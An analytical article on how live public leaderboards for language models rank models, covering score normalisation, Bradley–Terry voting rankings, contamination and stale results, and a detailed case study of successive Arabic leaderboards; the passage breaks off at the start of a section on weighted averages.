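# Live public leaderboards for language models: averaging, gaming and stale results

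## What live leaderboards are, and who relies on them

A live leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models that accepts new models and updates its results continuously. The best-known ones rank large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and come in two main designs. A benchmark leaderboard tests every model on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and usually ranks the models by average score. On a voting leaderboard, people compare two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one, and the ranking is computed from the votes. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly downloadable models, opened the most widely used benchmark leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard, in 2023. In April of that year, researchers mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, started the most prominent voting leaderboard,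 Chatbot Arena, now called Arena.

### From submission to rank

A team at Hugging Face tried to reproduce the published results of several models, but found scores without the code behind them, many obtained with prompts that gave the model its best chance of scoring well. The team built the Open LLM Leaderboard to test every model on the same questions in the same order. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the post that announced the leaderboard's second version in June 2024, reports more than two million visitors over the preceding ten months. The leaderboard is no longer live, and Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it as archived.

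Suppose a small team has fine-tuned an open model, or trained it further on the team's own examples, and wants to compare it with others. The team submits the model, and a public request file records who sent it and the submission's progress. According to Hugging Face's *FAQ*, the model must work with a stable release of the company's software library, so that unvetted code doesn't run on the company's machines. Closed models, which outsiders can use only through the owner's servers, cannot enter because the owner could change them without notice and Hugging Face could not rerun them on its own hardware.

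The model then waits in a queue. The first version of the board took submissions in order of arrival and ran them on spare capacity on the company's research cluster. Some users sent in many variants at once, so the second version let logged-in users vote on which models to test first. If a corrupted file or a hardware fault ends a run, the model drops out of the queue and the team has to look up its status in the request file.

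When a model's turn comes, the LM Evaluation Harness, a program that the non-profit EleutherAI maintains, turns each question into a prompt with fixed wording. Often a few solved examples precede the question to show the model what an answer should look like. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the program can compare the probabilities of the listed options and give a point if the correct one is most probable. It can also let the model write an answer and check that.

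The choice of program can change both the scores and the order of the models. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on the board than in Meta's own paper on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. Hugging Face staff ran the same questions through three programs and published the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* One program compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, another had the model write a letter, and the Harness compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6 per cent, 63.7 per cent and 48.8 per cent respectively. Falcon-40B trailed LLaMA-65B by almost eight points under the letter-probability method but led it by almost four under the Harness. A score from the board is therefore comparable only with scores from the same version of the same program, which is why Hugging Face later kept the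 board to one fixed version.

After the run, the program writes the scores to a public dataset, and the board ranks the model by its average score. Anyone can view the individual questions and answers. Users can also flag a model that they suspect was trained on the test or copied from another model without attribution.

### The two suites and the normalised score

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) lists the board's four original benchmarks as ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a short description), MMLU and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). The later list in Obot's *Leaderboard of LLM Leaderboards* adds Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), for a total of six.

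This suite lasted about a year. By June 2024 new models were reaching the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. This is called saturation, where most good models score so close to a benchmark's maximum that it no longer separates them. GSM8K and TruthfulQA suffered from contamination, which is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Both had ended up in datasets that developers used for fine-tuning. MMLU also contained mistakes, and the GSM8K scoring treated a colon as the end of an answer, which penalised wordy models. Some models, mostly from the Chinese company 01-ai, had scored zero on GSM8K because of such limitations but then did fairly well on a harder mathematics test.

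Contamination can happen by accident, and in 2024 there was no reliable way to detect it, according to Alina Lozovskaia, one of the board's maintainers, in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison*. Contamination can lead to overfitting to a leaderboard, where a model's score improves on the board's own tests but not as much on other tests of the same ability. A stale result is a listed score that no longer describes the current model, test or field. LLaMA-65B's score of 48.8 per cent became stale when volunteers rewrote the Harness's MMLU scoring to match the original method, and Hugging Face had to start rerunning all the models.

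The second suite replaced everything. Hugging Face's *About* page gives the settings:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Solved examples in the prompt | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across subjects; a harder, cleaned-up MMLU | 5 | 10 |
| GPQA | Biology, physics and chemistry at doctoral level | 0 | 4 |
| BBH | 23 tasks in logic, arithmetic and language | 3 | 2 to 19 |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries and similar puzzles of about 1,000 words | 0 | 2, 3 or 5 |
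| MATH, level 5 | The hardest high-school competition problems | 4 | None; the answer must match exactly |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions, such as "include keyword x" | 0 | None; a strict check of the instruction |

The last column causes a difficulty for anyone who wants an average. A model that guesses blindly gets about 50 per cent on a two-option test and nothing on MATH. The first version ignored this and averaged raw percentages, as a maintainer confirmed in reply to Abulaphia, in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?* The second version rescales each score first, so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100:

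normalised score = 100 × (raw − chance) / (100 − chance)

The raw and chance scores are both percentages. A raw score of 40 on GPQA, where chance is 25, becomes 100 × 15 / 75 = 20. The same raw score becomes 33.3 on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10, and stays at 40 on MATH, where chance is 0.

Hugging Face illustrates the effect on ranks with two imaginary models and two tests, one with written answers and one with two options per question. Model A scores 0 and 52, model B scores 10 and 40. On raw averages A wins, 26 to 25. But 52 on a two-option test is barely better than a coin and normalises to 4, while 40 is worse than a coin and the board sets anything below chance to 0. The averages become 2 for A and 5 for B, and B is ahead. (The announcement misprints the values in between; these follow from the formula.)

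The method multiplies each raw point above chance by 100 / (100 − chance), which is 2 for a two-option test, 1.33 for four options, 1.11 for ten and 1 for written answers. Lozovskaia told InfoQ that this gives more weight to benchmarks on which models perform close to random, but the multiplier depends only on the number of options, so an easy two-option test gets the same boost as a hard one. The claim that "each benchmark counts equally" is therefore true only for a chosen scale, and another scale can produce a different ranking.

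The same step also involves smaller, less visible choices. In *Raw results to normalized results*, Ilyasch2 could not reproduce the board's MuSR scores from the raw ones. The maintainers explained that they normalise each of the three puzzle types separately, using its own chance level, before averaging. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, another user, ekurtic, pointed out that about 17 per cent of that test's questions have fewer than ten options. Chance is therefore somewhat above 10 per cent, and a model that only guesses scores slightly above zero when it should score zero.

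When the second version of Hugging Face's leaderboard launched, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, led with an average of 43.02, and Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct came second with 36.67. The Llama model scored only 4.92 on GPQA, which the leaderboard's formula converts from a raw 28.7 per cent on a test where guessing yields 25. The version without chat fine-tuning scored 19.67 on the same test. Hugging Face itself pointed out this gap and advised readers with a particular use in mind to look at the individual benchmark scores.

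### Ranking by votes

Chatbot Arena's founders wanted to test models on open-ended requests that no answer key can mark, such as a letter of condolence, and on fresh requests that developers could not have trained on beforehand. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any request, and the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor votes for one, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until a winner emerges. The names appear after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ* only votes cast before they appear count. By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models, with 77 per cent of the conversations in English. Under the current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes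 to appear on the leaderboard.

The simplest ranking would count how often each model wins. That is unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that turns wins and losses between pairs into one strength score for each competitor. Write π_i for the strength of model i, a positive number. Then

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

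A model of strength 3 beats a model of strength 1 with probability 3/4. Only the ratio of strengths matters, so strengths of 30 and 10 would give the same probability.

In practice, the strengths are calculated from the votes. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. If C's strength is set at 1, B's must be 3, since 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and A's must be 4.5, since 4.5/(4.5 + 3) = 0.6. The formula then predicts that A would beat C with probability 4.5/5.5, or about 82 per cent, even though no votes compare the two directly. With dozens of models and thousands of votes, no set of strengths fits every pair exactly, so a computer searches for the set that makes the observed votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues also compute a margin of error for each strength, which gives a range of likely values. They set a model's rank at one plus the number of models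 whose range lies entirely above its own, so models whose strengths are too similar to separate can share a rank.

That 82 per cent is reliable only if the assumptions behind it hold. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, sets out the main ones. One is that the votes come from a fair sample of contests. Arena corrects for uneven pairing by weighting each vote by the inverse of the chance that its pair would come up, so if the site shows one pair twice as often as another, each vote on that pair counts half as much. But the weights cannot correct for selection that happens outside the pairing, such as when a developer tests several private variants and publishes only the best.

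A second requirement is that A's edge over B and B's edge over C add up to a larger edge for A over C, as the example assumed. Preferences may not work this way. Voters could favour A over B for its tone, B over C for its accuracy and C over A for its brevity, and a single strength score for each model cannot represent all three preferences.

Giving each model a single number also assumes that the model, the voters and the kinds of request stay the same throughout. If programmers cast the votes on A and B in spring, and schoolchildren cast those on B and C in autumn, the 82 per cent describes neither group. Finally, a chain of contests has to link every model to every other. Without the votes between B and C, the data would hold no information about how A compares with C. Live boards risk losing such links because they keep adding new models and withdrawing old ones from the contests.

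Governments use the method too. France's government runs a voting site, compar:IA, and published a Bradley–Terry ranking from it in November 2025, with weekly updates. The paper *compar:IA* (2026) lists the mix of prompts and the self-selection of users among the influences on the votes, and describes the positions as "indicative rather than definitive".

### Who uses the rankings, and for what

Visitor counts show that people look at leaderboards, but not what they do next. The closest evidence comes from *The Trust Paradox*, for which Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for 30 to 45 minutes each. They recruited the researchers through the University of Waterloo in Canada and by word of mouth. Three worked on natural language processing, the field that builds and tests language models, and the others worked in areas including human–computer interaction,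 systems and privacy.

All eight researchers said they distrusted the rankings but used them as a rough aid. One described a ranking as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space". It shortens the list of models worth trying, and the researcher then runs their own tests. Seven of the eight knew that developers can tune a model to a fixed benchmark. The three language researchers also followed the leaderboards because reviewers of their papers expect a comparison with the best current models. Nobody in the other fields reported that pressure.

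The paper's counts suggest that the paradox is less widespread than its summary implies. Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and only three were coded as using one to filter their options. Seven named colleagues' recommendations as their main way of choosing a model. For several participants, then, "use despite distrust" can hardly describe a settled habit. The finding that all eight preferred voting leaderboards to benchmark leaderboards also needs care, because the interviewer had shown everyone a short visual guide to the two designs, and at least one participant had never seen a leaderboard before.

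Eight interviews can show that people use rankings in a particular way and why, but not how common that use is. Even if the eight had been drawn at random from all computer scientists, the usual 95 per cent interval for the true share would run from about 9 to 76 per cent for a result of three out of eight, and from about 63 per cent upwards for eight out of eight. The sample was not random, and Sadeghi and colleagues do not claim that their findings generalise.

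Two larger studies reached some of the same conclusions. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews about benchmarks in general, not only leaderboards, with 19 people in the United States who work in research, product development or policy. All of them used scores to compare models. A low score could stop a model's release, but a high score did not guarantee it. In academic research, a better score was often enough by itself, and one participant described beating the benchmark as a condition of publication. Participants who had to release products or advise on policy wanted to know whether a model was good enough for the task, which a ranking does not show, and many built their own tests. One engineer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark.

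The people in both studies were mostly specialists, unlike many of the officials who have to choose a model for a city. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people across the City of Amsterdam, from data scientists to policymakers. They found existing leaderboards hard to navigate, and even the technical staff did not know benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC or how to interpret the scores. They also said raw scores would incline them to simply take the top model and pass over others that might work as well in practice and suit the city's values better. They were predicting their own behaviour, but the prediction is the opposite of what the Waterloo researchers described. The most likely explanation is that people need to know how a score is produced before they discount it.

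## Case study: the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard and its successors

The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard opened in May 2024 and replaced nearly all of its tests nine months later. By 2026 it had several rivals, including one from its own sponsor.

### The first version

Three organisations launched the board: 2A2I, an Arabic AI initiative; Hugging Face; and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the Abu Dhabi research institute that builds the Falcon models. TII's *Introducing the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard* (2024) says they did so because research was skewed towards English, although more than 380 million people speak Arabic. Hugging Face's *The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard 2* (2025) also gives a practical reason. Earlier Arabic boards either showcased one author's benchmark or had developers run the tests themselves and send in a file of scores that nobody could reliably check. The new board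 ran every model itself, on computing that TII donated.

The first suite had 14 benchmarks, all multiple-choice or yes/no. According to the board's code on Hugging Face, only two originated in Arabic: AlGhafa, TII's collection of reading, sentiment and question-answering tasks, and ACVA, which covers Arab culture and values. The code lists the other twelve as translations, including Arabic versions of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. The prompts included no solved examples. Like the Harness on the English board, a program called LightEval scored models by comparing the probabilities of the answer texts, with an adjustment for length.

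The code gives each benchmark one column, regardless of size. ACVA's 58 datasets share a column as a single average, while COPA, a short test of cause and effect, has its own. In an equal average of 14 columns, each counts for 7.1 per cent.

By January 2025, developers had submitted more than 700 models from over 180 organisations, and the site had drawn 46,000 visitors. Over 70 per cent of the models were chat or fine-tuned models and only 11 per cent were pretrained ones, so the board was largely comparing adaptations of a much smaller number of base models. In its launch post, TII had urged readers to fine-tune the board's top models and "climb the ranks to the first place". According to the board's page, however, the maintainers might delete models trained on the test questions.

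Ali El Filali, the board's lead author, described an experiment on GPQA, a doctoral-level science test, in a post on Hugging Face's *Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard* page. Researchers trained one model on the test's answers, then trained a second, tiny model on other data to imitate the first. The second model scored about 75 per cent. El Filali thought some developers had done the same, which would explain "many models" with suspicious results, particularly on non-English leaderboards, but named none of the models and reported no check.

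Another of El Filali's posts reports that on boards that score answer probabilities, such as this one, further fine-tuned models tended to beat their originals. On AraGen, a board that has models write their answers, Qwentile2.5-32B-Instruct scored slightly below the Qwen model it came from, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Overfitting to a leaderboard would produce this pattern, but so would honest fine-tuning that makes a model better at picking options and no better at writing. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

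### Why the team replaced it

Version 2 of the leaderboard opened on 10 February 2025. The team gave three main reasons for it: most of the tests were translated, often by machine; models had saturated some of them; and AlGhafa's scoring had a bug.

The case against translation concerned both language and content. On language, alielfilali01 (2024) compared several Arabic translations of MMLU in *Add new Arabic benchmarks and update existing tasks*, the proposal that added version 2's tests to LightEval. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 55.4 per cent on a human translation, 51.0 on the machine translation that the first board used and 37.9 on Okapi, a translation by GPT-3.5. El Filali judged the ordinary machine translation competitive with the human one and the Okapi version flawed. The first board's HellaSwag and ARC Challenge columns probably suffered more than its MMLU column, because both their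 task names contain the word "okapi".

A better translation doesn't change what knowledge a test requires. According to a post on the board's Hugging Face page, more than 200 contributors to a project called Global-MMLU marked the MMLU questions that need regional or cultural knowledge, and 85 per cent of those needed Western knowledge. Version 2 nevertheless kept a human translation of MMLU, which is in good Arabic but has the same questions as the English test.

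The saturated tests were ACVA and Toxigen, a test about toxic language, on which models of quite different sizes got similar scores.

The AlGhafa bug was less visible because nothing crashed. The scoring code checked the text of the options when it should have checked the index of the option a model chose. The team called this "not entirely incorrect". Strong models were almost unaffected, but some small or weak ones lost up to 20 points. The announcement on Hugging Face doesn't list them. If the 20 points refer to the AlGhafa score, which seems the natural reading, a model's average across 14 equally weighted columns would fall by up to 20 / 14, or about 1.4 points. On a crowded board, that is enough to change a model's rank without looking odd.

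The same proposal contains a worse example that involved no bug at all. Hugging Face staff asked whether El Filali's way of running ArabicMMLU, a set of school-exam questions written in Arabic, gave the same scores as LightEval's existing one. El Filali expected no difference, then ran six models from the Jais family, made by the Abu Dhabi company Inception, through both:

| Model | El Filali's version | LightEval's existing version |
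|---|---|---|
| Jais 2.7B | 29.5 | 27.6 |
| Jais 2.7B chat | 50.3 | 51.5 |
| Jais 6.7B | 29.6 | 28.0 |
| Jais 6.7B chat | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Jais 30B | 51.6 | 41.0 |
| Jais 30B chat | 60.7 | 62.7 |

The 30B base model beats the 2.7B chat model by one point in the first column and loses to it by ten in the second. A Hugging Face engineer noticed that base models generally did better with El Filali's code and chat models did better with the other version. El Filali guessed that chat models have learned that they should answer with a letter, while base models put more probability on continuing the text. Both versions are defensible tests, and a developer who knows which one a leaderboard uses can partly predict which models will score better on it.

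Version 2 started again with about 80 models instead of 700. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct took first place overall from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B, and Qwen2-72B overtook its successor, Qwen2.5-72B, among pretrained models. The team attributed these changes to the new Arabic and safety tests and the different pool of models. But it had also repaired AlGhafa and begun to wrap prompts in each chat model's own format. Because all of this changed at once, nobody can say how much each change contributed.

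To see whether version 2's ranking agreed with others, the team compared five models on it, on AraGen and on an Arabic board from SEAL, the evaluation laboratory of the company Scale. The SEAL board relies on human preferences over 1,000 private prompts. In the announcement, the team called the correlation notable. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct came first on version 2 and AraGen, and third on SEAL.

The check doesn't contradict the new ranking, but with only five models it could hardly have done so. If one model is first on one list and third on the other, the highest possible rank correlation between the two lists (Spearman's measure, where 1 is perfect agreement) is 0.7, and two random orderings of five models reach 0.7 or more about 12 per cent of the time. One of the five may also have been a different version on SEAL, which listed "Jais Adapted 70B". The team presumed this was the pretrained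 version, while the other two boards had tested the chat version.

### What goes into the version 2 average

| Benchmark | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| AlGhafa | Sentiment, facts and reading comprehension | Human-curated Arabic |
| ArabicMMLU | Almost 15,000 school-exam questions in 40 tasks | Arabic |
| EXAMS | High-school exam questions | Arabic |
| ArbMMLU-HT | The 57 subjects of MMLU | Human translation from English |
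| MadinahQA | Arabic language and grammar | Arabic |
| AraTrust | 522 questions on safety and truthfulness | Arabic |
| ALRAGE | Written answers based on passages from 40 Arabic books | Model-written questions that Arabic speakers checked |

The first six are multiple-choice. For ALRAGE, the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores each written answer from 0 to 10 against a reference answer. The judge comes from a family of models that the board also ranks.

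The announcement doesn't state how the board weights these seven, but the developers who report the score take a plain average. *Jais 2* (2026), the paper on Inception's newer models, calls its figure a macro-average, which means every benchmark counts equally, whatever its size. The six scores it prints for Cohere's Command R7B Arabic do average to exactly 65.59, the figure in its last column.

The seven benchmarks have equal weight, so ArabicMMLU and EXAMS, the two taken directly from school exams, make up 29 per cent of the average. Adding MMLU, which also consists of exam questions, some at university or professional level, brings the share to 43 per cent. With MadinahQA's grammar questions, 57 per cent of the score comes from the kind of question a teacher might set. No benchmark in the suite is devoted to mathematics or programming, and only ALRAGE requires models to write their answers.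 The team hoped for Arabic benchmarks in mathematics and reasoning.

Because the benchmarks are weighted equally, one AraTrust question moves the average about 27 times as much as one from ArabicMMLU, which has far more questions. Weighting every task equally would be just as arbitrary, because ArabicMMLU's 40 tasks and MMLU's 57 would make up roughly nine tenths of the score.

### Scores without the board

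The latest addition with a firm date is a result for noon-7b, a model from the company Naseej, which appears in the Hugging Face upload log on 24 March 2025. The log also shows that AIDC-AI, part of Alibaba, entered four versions of one model, Marco-LLM-AR, between 12 February and 8 March, well within version 2's limit of five submissions per organisation per week. The history of Hugging Face's *Open-Arabic-LLM-Leaderboard* repository shows that someone updated the site's list of required software at the end of April. In August 2026 Inception still listed both versions of the leaderboard in its collection of Arabic leaderboards. A public page and an updated software list don't show that the board is still testing models, and it is unclear whether or when it stopped.

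Indirect evidence suggests that the board had fallen behind by spring 2026. *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026) compares a new model, Arabic-DeepSeek-R1, with the board's leader on each benchmark and with TII's Falcon-H1-Arabic-34B. The Falcon model beat the board's leaders on AlGhafa and the translated MMLU, so it would have led on both if the board had listed those scores.

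TII had already announced that Falcon-H1-Arabic topped the board, and Computer Weekly repeated the claim. TII said in the announcement that it had run the tests itself, on different software from the board's, with differences "typically under one point". TII may well have had the best open model on these tests, but it based its claim on its own scores being higher than those displayed on the board. That is close to the arrangement that the board's founders had set out to replace.

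Developers still quote the suite, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), on a family of Arabic models from Qatar, reports a single "OALL-v2" column. The Jais 2 paper uses the board's software but leaves out ALRAGE and averages the other six benchmarks. This raises the exam share further, to between a third and two thirds, depending on what counts as an exam. If small models do especially badly on ALRAGE, as the board's team suspected, leaving it out helps them most.

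*AQL-Lite* (2026) averages all seven and tests its own 12-billion-parameter model with the board's software, but takes its competitors' scores from a different board, HELM Arabic. The model scores 75.3, just above the 74.6 of Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The paper warns that such comparisons are "indicative rather than exact". The warning applies to a lead of 0.7 points, since two ways of running ArabicMMLU alone had given one Jais model scores ten points apart.

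### QIMMA: checking the questions first

TII's researchers published their own successor, QIMMA (Arabic for "summit"), in April 2026. It draws on 14 existing benchmarks with more than 52,000 questions in seven domains, from school science to Moroccan law and poetry. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on the older board, criticise version 2 of that board for keeping some translated material and never checking the quality of its questions.

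Two language models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, first mark every question against ten yes/no criteria. According to the paper, native Arabic speakers then review a question if either model gives it fewer than 7 points out of 10 or if the two disagree strongly. *QIMMA*, the Hugging Face post that announced the board, describes a harsher rule, under which questions that both models reject are removed without human review and people see only those that one model rejects. The difference matters for anyone reusing the method, because the second rule can remove a sound question that no person has read.

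The check removed 588 questions, about 1.1 per cent of the total. ArabicMMLU lost the most, 436 of its 14,163 questions (3.1 per cent), followed by MizanQA, on Moroccan law, which lost 41 (2.3 per cent). AraTrust lost none. In some ArabicMMLU subjects the check removed more than 80 per cent of the questions, which AlQadi and colleagues attribute to how that source material was processed. The faults were basic: answer keys that pointed to nonexistent options, questions about missing tables, garbled text and duplicates. In a few cultural questions, the answer marked correct was a stereotype about a whole nation.

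The paper's results section gives no scores on the uncleaned questions, so we can only put a limit on how much these faults distorted earlier rankings. Removing 3.1 per cent of a benchmark can change a model's score on it by at most 3.1 points, and a 14-benchmark average by at most 0.22. That is reassuring for the overall rankings, but some ArabicMMLU subjects lost most of their questions, and earlier scores on those subjects were too unreliable to quote.

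The two programming benchmarks needed much more work. QIMMA uses Arabic versions of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which run tests on the code a model writes from a short description of a program. The team rewrote 145 of the 164 descriptions in the first (88 per cent) and 308 of the 378 in the second (81 per cent), but did not change the tests. Some edits repaired corrupted text or clarified whether a range includes its end point. Others only made the Arabic more idiomatic, so the percentages overstate how many tasks were broken.

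QIMMA then averages four kinds of score. Most benchmarks use the share of correct answers. MizanQA, where a question can have several right options, uses the probability the model assigns to those options. Programming benchmarks use the share of problems solved at the first attempt. Written answers get a BERTScore, which uses a smaller language model to compare an answer word by word with a reference answer and measure how similar they are. Unlike Hugging Face's second English suite, QIMMA doesn't rescale these scores to a common zero.

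In the paper's selection of 14 models, Jais-2-70B-Chat leads with 65.81 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct follows with 65.75. The paper's text gives the gap as about 0.25, but it is 0.06. The order would have reversed if Qwen had answered two more questions correctly on AraDiCE-Culture, a benchmark of 180 questions. The models differ far more on some individual benchmarks, with Jais 19 points ahead on ArabCulture and 29 behind on MBPP+.

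The published scores allow other averages, and the winner depends on which one the board chooses:

| Model | Mean of 14 benchmarks (QIMMA's ranking) | Mean of 7 domains | Mean of 13 benchmarks, without poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-2-70B-Chat | **65.81** | 65.15 | 66.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 65.75 | **65.80** | 66.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 63.96 | 61.24 | **67.00** |

Counting each domain once doubles the weight of safety and poetry, which have one benchmark each, and puts Qwen first. Dropping the poetry benchmark, FannOrFlop, puts Llama first. Each bold figure is also the highest among all 14 models in the paper.

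The poetry scores are suspect. Models must explain verses in a strict output format, and their scores run from 0.02 for Fanar-1-9B to 93.10 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Even a model that can't explain Arabic poetry would produce some text resembling the reference, so the 0.02 looks like a failure to follow the format. The 93.10 is just as strange, because the 14B and 72B models in the same series scored 56.87 and 57.51. If the 32B model had scored about the same as those two, its average would drop from 63.26 to about 60.7 and it would rank below the model that came tenth. QIMMA had cleaned this benchmark by removing 43 questions, but the problem seems to be in the scoring, which a check of the questions doesn't cover.

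There is similar doubt about the model ranked last in the paper, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which averaged 32.10. AlQadi and colleagues blame limited ability in Arabic, but its low scores may reflect the test procedure as much as its Arabic. The model is built to reason in writing before it answers, and QIMMA allows this only on tasks with written answers. On multiple-choice questions, QIMMA takes the answer directly from the model's probabilities. The model scored 16.6 on PalmX, a multiple-choice test of Islamic and Arab culture, where guessing among four options would give 25. Yet it solved 60 per cent of the MBPP+ programming problems from their Arabic descriptions, compared with 44 per cent for the top-ranked Jais model.

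By late April 2026, two newer models led the live board, Qwen3.5-397B (68.06) and the Applied Innovation Center's Karnak (66.20). Their 1.86-point gap is more meaningful than one of 0.06, but Karnak would lead if HumanEval+ were excluded, because the Qwen model's 34-point advantage on that benchmark adds 2.4 points to the difference in averages.

### HELM Arabic: the same tests under other rules

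HELM is a testing framework from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. *HELM Arabic*, by Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, describes its Arabic leaderboard, which uses all seven benchmarks from version 2 but changes the procedure. The leaderboard labels the options with Arabic letters, draws at most 1,000 questions from each subset, and has models write the letter of their choice instead of comparing probabilities. It also publishes every request and response.

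The board turns off "thinking", the reasoning that many newer models write before they answer, and excludes any model that can't work without it. This keeps one condition the same for every model, but the ranking omits some strong competitors and shows only how well the rest answer without reasoning, a mode their users may never choose.

First place went to LLM-X, a closed model from Arabic.AI, the company that had built the board with Stanford's researchers. LLM-X had the highest mean and led on six of the seven benchmarks. *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry) describes a second board that the same team later built, again with Arabic.AI. LLM-X came first there too, scoring 0.826 against 0.738 for the best open model. The second board's ban on thinking excluded Google's Gemini 3 models by name.

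None of this shows that anyone favoured the partner. A company that specialises in Arabic ought to do well on Arabic tests, and outsiders can read all of LLM-X's answers. But they can't see how the company trained the model, or whether it did so with the seven public benchmarks in mind. The enterprise board's finance questions are machine-translated from English textbooks, a practice that the older Arabic board had just abandoned. LLM-X also scored a perfect 1 on the multiple-choice part, so that test was already saturated at launch for the leading model.

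The first HELM board also had a bug. Some questions in ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA refer to a passage, which the program left out of the prompt. A correction dated 3 June 2026 describes the effect as "slight changes to some scores". The repaired results appeared as version 2.0.0, while the original post kept the old ones, with a note. AQL-Lite, written in October, gives Qwen3-235B 78.6, the same score as in the original post. The repair may not have changed that average, but a reader of the paper has no way to tell.

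Mai and colleagues found that open models built for Arabic did worse than general multilingual ones, and suggested that this was because the Arabic models were old, since the newest family in the group dated from October 2024. QIMMA's results support this explanation. The newer Jais 2 scored highest of the paper's 14 models on both ArabicMMLU and AraTrust. The Jais 2 paper had reported the same two wins among its own selection of models, and TII, as a competitor, had no reason to favor Jais 2. When rivals report the same result on named benchmarks, that is better evidence of a model's strength than its place in either average.

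### BALSAM, AraGen and SILMA's board

Other Arabic leaderboards tried to avoid the weaknesses of a fixed public test. BALSAM, from the Saudi data and AI authority SDAIA and the King Salman Global Academy for Arabic Language, keeps its test sets private so that developers can't train on them. It is also by far the broadest. At its launch in September 2024, it had about 50,000 questions across 67 tasks, including grammar correction and paraphrasing. AlQadi and colleagues estimate that only about half of the benchmark originated in Arabic.

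AraGen, which Inception and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence opened in December 2024, drops multiple choice. Models write answers, and the board rates them on a measure called 3C3H, which covers correctness, completeness, conciseness, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The team keeps the tests private for one cycle, then replaces them. It asks developers to submit base models to the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard instead, according to AraGen's Hugging Face page. AraGen has since moved to Inception's *Multilingual Leaderboards*, next to a leaderboard for Hindi.

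SILMA.AI, a company that builds Arabic models on top of open ones, chose a small, hand-checked test. SILMA.AI's *ABBL* describes 470 questions covering 22 skills, sampled from 64 datasets, with separate rankings by model size and a mechanism for detecting contamination. A short test is easy to run and check, but its scores are imprecise. If each question is marked right or wrong, a model that gets 70 per cent of the 470 questions has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 4 points either way. For a single skill, with about 21 questions, the margin is about 20 points, so the scores for individual skills are only a rough guide.

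### How far the Arabic case generalises

Each of these boards has ties to a model developer. TII funded the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard and built QIMMA; Inception runs AraGen; SDAIA makes the ALLaM models; SILMA.AI and Arabic.AI sell their own models. El Filali, who led the first board and posts AraGen's results, is also an author of the Jais 2 paper. The results don't always match these interests. TII's Falcon models are absent from QIMMA's top ten of April 2026, and a competitor's model is third. But in a small field, the people who can build a good test often also train the models, and there is no Arabic board without such ties to compare the others with.

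The overlap also limits how much the boards' results can confirm one another. Version 2, HELM Arabic and QIMMA all use ArabicMMLU and AraTrust, so when the three boards agree on a model, part of that agreement comes from asking it the same questions. A wrong answer key in ArabicMMLU was therefore an error on all three boards.

Translation causes problems for boards in most languages other than English, but the scoring faults could occur in any language. They include a checker that compares the wrong thing, a passage missing from a prompt, and a format that suits base models better than chat models. Hugging Face's English board had a similar problem when LLaMA-65B's MMLU score changed by about 15 points depending on the program used to run the test. The Arabic cases came to light because the code or the questions were public, so we can't tell from them how often such faults occur on boards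 that publish less.

It also remains unclear whether the first board was gamed. El Filali's suspicion was plausible, since the board had 700 models, mostly fine-tuned, and publicly invited developers to compete for a higher rank. Testing it would have required giving the same models new questions of the same kind and checking whose scores fell. Version 2 gave different questions to about 80 models, and most of the original 700 were never retested.

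## Theory: what happens when many tests become one number

The three averages of QIMMA's scores had three different winners because they weighted the same tests differently. Any method that turns several scores into one gives each test some weight, even if nobody chose the weights.

### Every average is a choice of weights

Suppose two models take three tests. One test offers two options per question, another offers four, and the last asks for written answers.

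| | Two-option test | Four-option test | Written test | Raw average | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
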